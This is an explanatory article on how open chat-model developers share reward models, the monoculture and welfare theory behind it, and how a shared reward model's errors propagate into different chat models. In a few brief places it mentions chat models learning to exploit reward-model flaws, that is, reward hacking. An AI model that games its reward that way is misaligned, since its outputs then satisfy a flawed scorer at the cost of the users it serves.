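# Algorithmic monoculture and shared reward models: correlated failure across open chat models

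## Reward models, and what it means for developers to share one

An open chat model is one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. Its developers train it partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. Many developers get those judgements from a reward model, a second model that scores answers. A good reward model takes a lot of labelled data to build, so developers often download one that someone else has published. If several developers use the same one, its mistakes may end up in all of their chat models. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, and so far have studied it mainly in hiring and lending.

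### How developers make an open chat model

Developers first pretrain a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares a base model with a chat model made from it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

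Instruction tuning is the first part of that conversion. Developers continue next-token prediction on examples of requests followed by good answers, usually counting only the answer's tokens towards the training loss. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent result. But the model learns to imitate one answer per request, so it doesn't learn which of two passable answers people would prefer. Preference optimization adds that information by training the model towards preferred answers and away from the others. During this stage, researchers call the chat model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it could give to a prompt.

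Many recipes now also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or a set of tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used no reward model because they had a programmatic check for every prompt in this stage. No such check exists for advice, essays or ordinary conversation.

A current training recipe may contain all of these. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, lists five stages after pretraining: instruction tuning, more instruction tuning on long documents, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, preference optimization, and a short final stage that aligns answers with a written charter. Preference optimization raised the average on the team's own set of benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger,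 so the source of the preferences has a real effect on the finished model.

### What a reward model computes

A reward model takes a prompt and one complete answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score. They then train it on preference data, in which a person or an AI judge has marked one of two answers to each prompt as chosen and the other as rejected.

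The standard training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of $r_c$ and the rejected answer a score of $r_r$, the probability it assigns to the label being right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and the loss for that pair is $-\ln P$.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one with a strength equal to one minus the probability, which is 0.82 for the misordered pair and 0.18 for the correctly ordered one.

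The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss, so a score has no meaning by itself. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that raw scores from two reward models can't be compared either. They compared 27 models by how each one ordered pairs of answers. A reward model therefore makes an error when it gives the worse answer the higher score.

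Good reward models still make plenty of mistakes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on sets of four answers. Most sets had only one right answer, so guessing would succeed on those a quarter of the time. The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B from the Chinese company Skywork, averaged 84.1 out of 100 over six kinds of task. On prompts with a precise constraint, such as a ban on one letter of the alphabet, it picked the right answer only 66.3% of the time.

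### Three uses of a downloaded reward model

The classic use of a reward model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports using a downloaded reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in this way. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that also contains preference labels, but the developers did not use those labels and took every reward from Skywork's model. They used an open reward model so that others could reproduce this stage of training.

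A reward model can also pick the best of several sampled answers, which researchers call best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a version of Tülu 3 write 16 answers to each prompt, had 113 reward models rank them, and counted the top-ranked answer as the chat model's response. This doesn't change the chat model's weights, but if developers then train the chat model on the winning answers (rejection sampling), the reward model's choices do affect the weights.

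The remaining use is to label answer pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference data without running a reward model during training. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with a constant, beta, times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual procedure for making the pairs for writing tasks, which is to sample answers from the model, score them with a reward model, and assemble the scored answers into pairs. Its developers had trained their own reward model, but a downloaded one can be used in the same way.

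Two projects that put a downloaded model there used close relatives of DPO. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, describes scoring existing answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for a method called QRPO. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a Skywork V2 model of the same size and base scored five answers to each prompt, and the researchers took the resulting order as ground truth. Before they filtered the data, 444 of 3,854 prompts (11.52%) had at least two answers with exactly the same score, partly because the reward model ran at low numerical precision. Because the order is treated as ground truth, any misordered pair that survives the filter goes into training as a correct one.

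### Monoculture and homogenization

The term algorithmic monoculture has a narrow and a wide definition. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define it as the state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". Their model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which gives both firms the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the vendor and yet hire worse people on average than if both had relied on their own judgement, even if nothing goes wrong with the algorithm.

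In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the definition of algorithmic monoculture to include systems that are similar because they share components, such as training data or an underlying model. The wider definition is needed in machine learning because developers share datasets and pretrained models far more often than entire products. The harm that concerned them, which they named outcome homogenization, occurs when all the decision-makers fail the same individuals more often than their separate failure rates imply. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that sharing components leads to this outcome.

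Homogenization describes the results systems produce, and it can occur without monoculture, which describes how people built them. For example, hiring managers who have never shared a tool may hold the same prejudice and reject the same applicants. Likewise, two chat models with nothing in common could both fail a question simply because it is hard.

There is also some evidence that monoculture can occur without much homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built on one shared pretrained model, CLIP, failed on the same faces less consistently than classifiers trained from scratch. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a model, because the from-scratch classifiers shared the celebrity photographs as training data, and the researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept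 the classifiers built on it from picking up quirks of that dataset. In other experiments, on credit and census records, models trained on exactly the same records generally failed the same people more consistently than models trained on separate samples. The hypothesis that sharing components homogenizes outcomes may therefore hold for some components and not others, so researchers need to test it for reward models in particular.

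### From hiring to chat models

In the analogy to chat models, the developers are the decision-makers, the reward model is the shared algorithm, and the trained models' answers are the outcomes. The rejected applicant corresponds to a prompt that every model answers badly, or to the person who typed it.

Reward models differ in one important way from the shared ranking in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, where the firm hires whoever is ranked first. A reward model normally scores answers only during training, and developers then ship the chat model without it. Whether a wrong score leads to a wrong answer also depends on the base model, the choice of prompts, the other training stages and the strength of the optimization, all of which can differ between developers. Two chat models trained on the same reward model can therefore still answer differently, whereas two firms with the same deterministic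 screening system and the same criteria must reject the same people. Best-of-N sampling at the moment of answering is closest to the hiring case, because the reward model does choose what the user sees, though from candidates that differ between chat models.

Chat models also do not compete for answers the way firms compete for candidates. The proof about worse hires depends on each hire taking a candidate away from a rival firm, so that theorem does not transfer as it stands. The worry about people whom every available system fails does transfer.

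### Four degrees of sharing

Developers share a reward model most completely when they use the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. A given answer then gets the same score from every developer, errors included, even if their policies have little in common. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, used a single Skywork checkpoint to supply the reward for a Gemma 2 model from Google and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba. This kind of sharing can be hard to spot from model names. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* as Skywork's Llama-based reward model with a new scoring layer on top.

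Developers can also share only preference data, which links their models more loosely. The reward models used for Rufus-Air and the first Apertus have different weights and base models, but Skywork trained both on preference pairs from one collection, SynPref-40M (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). They score 78.2 and 84.1 on RewardBench 2, so they cannot make all the same mistakes. Other teams also train on Skywork data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a new reward model trained on 130,000 examples, mostly from public datasets that include an earlier Skywork set of 80,000 pairs.

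Sound engineering advice may push developers from sharing a reward model's checkpoint to sharing only its recipe. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a single policy by reinforcement learning, the results dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. They recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model rather than using its checkpoint. A developer who follows this advice trains new weights, but quite possibly on the same data.

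Different reward models can also be built on the same base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) discuss two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variance in how differently they ranked single words. That is a lot for something most people would not consider part of preference training, although one-word answers are very different from what chat models usually write.

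Finally, developers can share an AI judge, a general language model that they prompt to grade answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt, scoring them with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and pairing the highest and lowest for DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, also reports using an unnamed frontier model as a judge. For version 1.5, the Apertus team replaced Skywork's reward model with two judges from Alibaba's Qwen family and took its prompts from a public set made for another open model, Olmo 3. If monoculture were measured by reward-model downloads, Apertus would appear to have left it, though it may only have moved to another one.

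Whether sharing a reward model hurts users depends first on how many developers choose the same one, and why, and on whether its errors survive training and enter different chat models. It also depends on whether those chat models then fail the same prompts more often than their separate failure rates imply, and whether the reward model is the cause or a common base model would have had the same effect. Two further questions are what happens when a popular reward model is faulty or has been tampered with, and whether using several would help. No known study follows a single reward model through all these steps. The available evidence is piecemeal, with some measured on reward models, some on finished chat models, and some taken from hiring, lending and computer security.

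## Why developers choose the same reward model, and how far they have done so

Downloading a reward model costs far less than training one, and a public model trained on millions of preference pairs may well be better than one a small team could build. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem about hiring shows that a similar choice can lead to a bad outcome even when each firm chooses sensibly. Chat developers have the same incentive to use a shared model, though sharing can do harm for a different reason.

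### Two firms and one better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model starts with a pool of candidates, each with a fixed value that is the same for every firm. Firms see only rankings that get the order partly wrong, not the values themselves. An accuracy parameter controls how wrong the rankings are. Raising it increases the average value of the top-ranked candidate, and at very high accuracy the ranking is almost always correct.

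Two firms each hire one person. Each firm uses either a private ranking of the candidates, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. Chance then decides which firm hires first. That firm hires its top candidate, and the other hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

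Sharing the vendor's list hurts the firm that picks second, because that firm has to take the vendor's second choice. If it had its own list, it could take its own first choice whenever the two lists disagreed about who was best.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first, a "preference for the first position", is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings have different top candidates, the top candidate on each list is still worth more, on average, than the second. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that chooses second. The other condition, a "preference for weaker competition", is that the second firm does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best candidate available.

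Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is some higher accuracy for the shared ranking at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that accuracy, the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used their private rankings.

The proof gradually raises the accuracy of the shared ranking, starting from the accuracy of the private ones. Suppose a firm's rival already uses the shared ranking. At equal accuracy, the firm does better with a private ranking, by the first condition. When the shared ranking is very accurate, the firm does better with that, so at some accuracy in between it does equally well with either. By the second condition, what it gets at that accuracy is less than it would get if both firms used private rankings. The same is true for its rival, so both firms are worse off sharing a ranking than if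 neither had adopted it. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but a small enough improvement doesn't make up for the loss.

A small case shows how this looks in numbers. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. Let the factor be 0.5 for private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one. The private rankings then put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared one does so 59.8% of the time. The model gives these average values for a firm's hire:

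| The firm's ranking | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Shared | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The shared ranking is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.236 each. They would have got 1.241 each if both had kept their private rankings. The firm that picks first gains from the change (from 1.429 to 1.472), but the firm that picks second loses more (from 1.054 to 1.000).

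In this example, the shared ranking works as intended and is more accurate than either private one. The loss comes from the second firm adding no information of its own. Older warnings about monoculture depend on a shock, like a disease that can destroy a whole crop of a single variety, but this loss occurs without one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

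The losses in their own examples are small. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare was about 4% lower under a shared ranking than under private ones. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth about 0.551 with sharing and 0.552 without it. The effect also depends on the kind of error. It disappears under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of rankings, where firms should use the most accurate ranking available. With 15 candidates and a certain type of noise, a firm can even do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The theorem therefore shows that sensible adoption can reduce welfare, but leaves open whether this usually happens and whether the loss is large.

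### What carries over to chat models

Chat developers don't compete for answers the way firms compete for candidates, so the loss in the theorem can't arise. If a shared reward model trains better chat models than the private alternatives, each developer that adopts it improves its own product without taking anything from the others.

Because of the same difference, one defence of monoculture doesn't apply to chat models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs is fixed (a point they take from a matching model by Peng and Garg). A candidate the first firm rejects may be the best one left for the next. They accept that this doesn't hold where one candidate can win everything. If every film award jury used the same ranking, for example, the same actor could win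 every award. Similarly, the number of prompts that all chat models fail isn't fixed, so sharing a reward model could raise it.

The incentive to share is, if anything, stronger for chat developers than for employers. In the three-candidate case, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking has a reason to keep its own. If its own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, the firm will switch only if the shared ranking does so more than about 59.3% of the time. A chat developer has no such reason to stay independent. It benefits from downloading a reward model that is only as good as one it could build itself, because downloading is cheaper.

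It is often better as well. *SimPO* (2024), a paper on a variant of DPO, gives an unusually direct measurement. It sampled answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and at first ranked them with a model called PairRM. In July 2024 it switched to ArmoRM, a stronger reward model that scores an answer on several qualities and combines them into one number. The trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, rose from 44.7 to 53.7. With the better labels, the choice between training algorithms also mattered less.

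Public rankings lead developers to the same few reward models. According to Ghazaryan and Dönmez, ArmoRM was at the top of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, when the model was released. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the current leader on RewardBench 2. The *Apertus* team cited that model's high benchmark rankings as a reason for using it. Researchers also have reason to share a reward model, because a comparison of two training methods is fair only if both use the same labels.

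Some developers might still want to be different. Hedden and Raghavan note that an awards show that always copied the others would lose its audience, and that people who use generative AI need to stand out from their competitors. Likewise, a chat model that succeeded where all the others failed could win over their users. But the developer would have to know where the others fail, which can't be learned from an average benchmark score, whereas SimPO's nine points were visible straight away.

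### When the cost falls on someone else

The harm from sharing in this setting is joint failure, and a small calculation shows how it can escape the developers' attention. Suppose two developers can each build a reward model with a 6% chance of a serious fault, or download a shared one with a 4% chance. A fault costs the developer who relied on the faulty reward model 1. Downloading therefore lowers each developer's expected cost from 0.06 to 0.04, whatever the other one does, and both download. (The percentages are invented.)

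Now consider the users. If only one chat model is faulty, they can switch to the other. If both are, outsiders bear an extra cost, $D$. With the shared reward model, both chat models fail together 4% of the time. With private ones whose faults are independent, this happens 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time. The total expected costs are

$$\text{shared: } 0.08 + 0.04D \qquad \text{private: } 0.12 + 0.0036D$$

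Sharing is worse overall when $D$ exceeds 0.04/0.0364, or about 1.1, so the extra harm to outsiders needs to be only slightly greater than the harm to one developer. Neither developer has a reason to take this extra harm into account, because neither bears it.

If one developer downloads the shared reward model and the other builds its own, the total is 0.10 + 0.0024$D$. This is always less than if both build their own, and it is less than if both share once $D$ exceeds about 0.53. Above that value, society would do best with one independent developer, but that developer would pay 0.02 more than necessary while other people got the benefit.

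The result depends heavily on the assumption that faults are independent. Hedden and Raghavan object to the same assumption in the hiring models, because recruiters share prejudices and algorithms share training data. Two private reward models trained on overlapping preference data could also fail together. If the correlation between their faults is 0.3, they fail together about 2.1% of the time instead of 0.36%, and sharing is worse only if $D$ exceeds about 2.1. At a correlation of about 0.65, the private models fail together as often as the shared model fails. Sharing is then better however large $D$ is, because the private models have more faults and give outsiders no extra protection.

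### Half the best possible welfare, for those who count

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the welfare loss could become. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, answered the question for a broader version of the hiring model that allows any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. They prove that welfare in any equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its choice alone, is at least half of the best achievable. The price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium, is therefore at most 2.

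The proof compares the hires in an equilibrium with those in the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, firms earlier in the order hire some of the people from the best arrangement before those people's own firms get a turn. If these people account for at least half of the best welfare, the bound holds because the equilibrium's hires include them. Otherwise, the people who are still available account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good as the available person it hires there. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best welfare.

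The bound can't be improved in general, as an example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows. A large pool contains two valuable candidates. One ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. With a less precise ranking, the firms would together hire both valuable candidates. Every firm rationally picks the first ranking, and as the number of firms grows, welfare falls towards half of what it could be.

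The theorem assumes that candidates never have negative value and that rankings are more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If bias makes the wrong order up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound weakens from 2 to 5. Without a limit on such biases, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude from this work that when firms can choose freely, the option of monoculture does only modest harm. But welfare in the theorem is the sum of the firms' gains. It excludes effects on rejected candidates, customers and the public, and the last step of the proof works only under this definition.

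The bound fails if losses to the public are counted. Using the numbers from the adoption example, suppose a sound chat model is worth 1 to its developer and a faulty one is worth nothing. For the developers alone, two downloads are the best outcome, worth 1.92 in total, compared with 1.90 for one download and 1.88 for none, so free choice leaves them no worse off. Once the public's loss $D$ is included, welfare is 1.92 − 0.04$D$ with two downloads and 1.90 − 0.0024$D$ with one. At $D$ = 25, welfare is 0.92 with two downloads and 1.84 with one, a ratio of exactly two, and any larger $D$ breaks the bound. At $D$ = 48, the developers' free choice has no net value, so no finite ratio would hold. A public loss 25 times as large as one developer's is plausible because some chat models have many millions of users. The theorem therefore limits only the harm developers do to one another, not the harm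 they do to users.

### Who has used the same reward model

The calculations assume that developers really do converge on the same reward model. The published record contains clear examples, mostly from research.

ArmoRM is the easiest to trace. After SimPO switched to it, the same Princeton group released a set of Llama 3 models trained on the new labels. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, lists seven of them, each trained with a different preference optimization method, alongside a dataset of about 61,800 rows with ArmoRM in its name. In *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, Meng, Xia and Chen report tuning Google's Gemma 2 9B on a similar ArmoRM dataset, so the same reward model influenced chat models from two companies' families.

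Other researchers followed the same set-up. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on a dataset with five answers per prompt, in which the answer ArmoRM scored highest became the preferred one and the answer it scored lowest became the rejected one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) used ArmoRM to score up to 200 sampled answers per prompt for Llama 3 and Mistral models. *RePO* (2025) reports using it to rank training data for a Llama 3 model. All three papers are about training methods, so the researchers had good reason to keep the labels constant. Few people are likely to use the resulting models, so these cases are better evidence that sharing a reward model is convenient than that it affects the public.

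Two Skywork cases are closer to real products. They use different checkpoints, so they share Skywork's preference data but not a single reward model. The reward model's role also differs between them. The Apertus team used Skywork's Llama-based reward model only for uncontroversial topics. They thought that ready-made reward models didn't reflect the values of a particular population, so for moral, political and cultural questions they had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B grade answers from 1 to 9 against a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe has eight stages, and Skywork's Qwen-based reward model supplies the reward only in the last. That stage raised the win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the tracked scores for mathematics and instruction following moved by at most 1.3 points. Any errors Rufus-Air inherited from that reward model are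 therefore more likely to appear in its open-ended writing than in its mathematics.

Other developers made their own training signals, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) lists the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, which run from the base model through instruction tuning and preference optimization to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute also publishes its own reward models, so other developers could end up sharing them.

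A handful of cases can't establish how common sharing is, and these come from teams that publish their recipes, who may not be typical. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write that practitioners "routinely download open RMs" and use them as they are, but give no count. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions about how developers set objectives and collected preferences to review the public documentation of six model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He found the use of preference data mostly well documented, but not how developers chose prompts or filtered the data, and he criticised recent releases for disclosing less about human feedback. He left out the French company Mistral because its documents gave so little detail. For one model, they mentioned only DPO on "a paired feedback dataset", without identifying who or what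 had labelled the pairs.

### Why downloads don't measure training use

Hugging Face publishes download counts for every model, but they do not measure how many developers use it. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests to its servers for certain files and collects no information from the user. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the figures are "not deduplicated by user", so a script that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. A reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* explains that even checking whether a small configuration file exists can count as a download. The running totals also sometimes go down, as the thread's title suggests.

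Publishers also know little about who uses their models. In *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked Hugging Face who was using his team's model, which had a million downloads. He was told that the site doesn't record which user downloads what, for privacy reasons.

Even a perfect count of users would overstate how many developers train chat models with a reward model, because many people download reward models for other purposes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, used four Skywork checkpoints as baselines for its own reward model and trained no chat model on any of them. Downloads can also understate a reward model's influence, because once someone publishes a dataset with ArmoRM's labels, other developers can train on those labels without downloading ArmoRM. The only good evidence that a developer trained with a reward model is the developer's own account of the training.

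### How many checkpoints there are in effect

If the shares were known, a single number could describe the concentration. Let $s_i$ be the share of chat models whose developers used reward-model checkpoint $i$. The effective number of checkpoints is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two chat models drawn at random, with replacement, used the same reward model checkpoint. If five checkpoints had equal shares, the sum would be 0.2 and the effective number would be 5. With shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.32 and the effective number is 3.1, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three equally popular checkpoints.

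Shared training data can reduce the effective number further. If the two most popular checkpoints learned from the same preference pairs and are counted as one, the shares become 70, 10, 10 and 10%, and the effective number falls to 1.9. Some leading reward models do share data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez point out that the developers of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, took their training data from Skywork's set of 80,000 pairs and used GPT-4o to label how much better each preferred answer was. INF-ORM scored highest on the original RewardBench among the reward models Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared. Someone who chose it over Skywork's for variety would have got a much larger network trained on largely the same judgements.

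Different networks trained on the same pairs still disagree on some answers, so counting two such reward models as one overstates their similarity. They can instead be counted as partly the same. If the top two checkpoints in the example count as half alike, the sum is 0.42 and the effective number is 2.4. The right degree of overlap depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, which can't be determined from their names and training data.

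Counting every chat model equally gives a research model that nobody uses the same weight as one with millions of users, so weighting the shares by use would make more sense for assessing public harm. Each developer that trains its own reward model adds a separate checkpoint, which raises the effective number. A low effective number wouldn't prove that chat models fail together, because training may not pass a shared reward model's errors on to them.

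By 2026, a count of reward models alone would miss much of the reward signal used in training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards instead of a learned reward model. The Rufus-Air team put the most reliable rewards early in training and the reward model last, partly to limit the time in which the chat model could learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. For open-ended conversation, though, *RRC* (2026) still describes reward models as necessary. The main alternative there is an AI judge, which developers can also share. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns that such judges may inherit biases from the language models they are built on. A useful effective number would therefore have to include judges, and treat two judges built on the same language model as at least partly the same.

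## How a reward model's errors enter different chat models

An error in a shared reward model can harm users only if training passes it on to the chat models they use. For the standard training objective, a short derivation gives how much a given error should change a chat model, and the predicted change is the same for every developer. Real training departs from this prediction in several ways, some of which researchers have measured.

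### From scores to probabilities

Developers who train a policy by reinforcement learning want a high average reward, but they also want the policy to stay near the starting model so that it keeps the abilities it already has. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective. For a single prompt, it is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

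where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The last term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the answers the policy writes. Beta sets the price of moving, so a small beta means strong optimization.

To find the best policy, define a new distribution

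$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \ln Z - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself, which is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

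Now take one flawed answer $f$ and one sound answer $s$ to the same prompt. Dividing their probabilities removes $Z$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(f)}{\pi^*(s)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(f)}{\pi_0(s)} + \frac{r(f) - r(s)}{\beta}$$

The final log-odds of the flawed answer equal its starting log-odds plus the reward difference divided by beta. Only the starting log-odds depend on the developer's base model. If a shared reward model wrongly scores the flawed answer two points higher than the alternative, every developer who trains with it at a beta of 1 adds 2 to the log-odds.

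Papers define beta in opposite ways. Christian and colleagues write the factor as $e^{\beta r}$ and the penalty as $1/\beta$, so a large beta in their notation means strong optimization. In either convention, beta is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. When beta is the penalty coefficient, for example, doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta.

DPO is derived from the same solution. But when a reward model only labels the pairs, DPO receives only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A pair that the reward model misorders by 0.01 then counts as much as one it misorders by 3, so small errors may do more damage through labels than they would as rewards.

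### Three developers and one mistake

Suppose that three developers' starting models have log-odds of −2, −1 and 0 for the flawed answer and, for simplicity, that each model can give only the flawed answer or the sound one. A reward model that gets the pair right scores the flawed answer one point below the sound one. An error of +3 changes this difference from −1 to +2. The table shows how often each chat model then gives the flawed answer, and how often all three do if each writes one answer independently.

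| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 27% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Correct reward, beta 1 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 0.15% |
| Shared error, beta 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 32% |
| Shared error, beta 0.5 | 88% | 95% | 98% | 82% |

Developer A's better starting model still gives some protection at a beta of 1, but almost none at 0.5. The difference in log-odds between A and C is 2 in every row, because training adds the same amount to both, but when the shares are near 100%, a difference of 2 barely changes them. Strong optimization also makes different base models answer alike when the reward model is right. With the correct reward and a beta of 0.5, the three shares would be 2, 5 and 12%.

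### The predicted correlation between two chat models

The same equation predicts how closely two chat models should agree over many prompts. Let each prompt have one flawed and one sound answer. The starting log-odds vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of $s_b$, independently for the two developers. The reward model's error varies with a standard deviation of $s_r$, and both developers get the same error on the same prompt. Each model's final log-odds then have a variance of $s_b^2 + s_r^2/\beta^2$. Only the second part is common to both, so the correlation is

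$$\rho = \frac{s_r^2/\beta^2}{s_b^2 + s_r^2/\beta^2}$$

With $s_b$ = 2 and $s_r$ = 1, the correlation is 0.2 at a beta of 1 and 0.5 at a beta of 0.5. Two chat models built from unrelated base models would therefore become moderately similar just because they share a reward model, and more similar the harder their developers optimize against it.

These values are illustrative because nobody has measured the two spreads for a real pair of developers. The formula assumes that both developers use the same beta, train on all the prompts, reach the optimum and make no later changes to their models. It also treats the correct part of the reward difference as constant across prompts. If that part varies too, the correlation rises, but this is harmless because the two models then agree more about which prompts they get right.

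The least realistic assumption is that the starting models are independent, because developers pretrain on much of the same public text. If the starting log-odds in the example already have a correlation of 0.5, the shared reward model raises it to 0.6 at a beta of 1 and to 0.75 at a beta of 0.5. Most of the final correlation would then come from the starting models. A high correlation between two finished chat models is therefore weak evidence that their reward model caused it, unless someone also measured the starting models.

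The reward error may not be independent of the starting model either. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight chat models to 977 prompts, and found a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from the model, or family of models, that each reward model was built on. A Llama-based reward model would then tend to give a better score to a mistaken answer typical of Llama models, and chat models built from Llama would be the most likely to produce that answer.

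### How far real training goes

The equation describes the optimal policy, and ordinary training stops long before reaching it. Malik and colleagues set beta to 0.05 in their main reinforcement learning experiments, as did Razin, Wang and colleagues in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). With that beta, a score difference of 1 should add 20 to the log-odds at the optimum, multiplying the odds by nearly 500 million. In the illustration above, the correlation would be 0.99, and the choice of base model would hardly matter.

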